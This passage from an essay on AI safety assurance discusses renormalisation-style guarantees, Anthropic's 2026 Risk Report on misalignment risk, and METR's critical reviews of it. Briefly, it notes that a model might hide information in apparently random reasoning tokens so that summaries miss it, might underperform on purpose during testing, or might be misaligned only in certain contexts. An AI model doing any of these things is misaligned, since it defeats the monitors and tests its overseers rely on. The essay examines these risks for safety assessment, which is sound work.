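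Greenspan and colleagues want renormalisation to provide a stronger kind of assurance, namely that no disturbance confined to the discarded details can change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They expect to get this first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they think a realistic version would be probabilistic rather than a strict bound. Compact proofs give strict guarantees, but so far only for very small networks.

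In physics, some quantities are *dangerously irrelevant*, meaning that they shrink under coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect at large scales. Similarly, a language model might hide information in apparently random tokens of its written reasoning, and a summary of the text's meaning would miss it.

Companies meanwhile have to decide whether to use their models without such guarantees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. The argument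 is more like the earthquake formula than aerodynamics because it relies on the record of similar systems, which is short.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions did not change.

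Their reasoning fits what current theories can support. Testers can look directly for the most a model can do, although a model might underperform on purpose. A claim that a capable model *won't* do something harmful has to cover situations that nobody has tried, and none of the nine theories supports such a claim. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes two of the gaps in the table: capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find than expected.

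An argument from limited capability also gets weaker as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.
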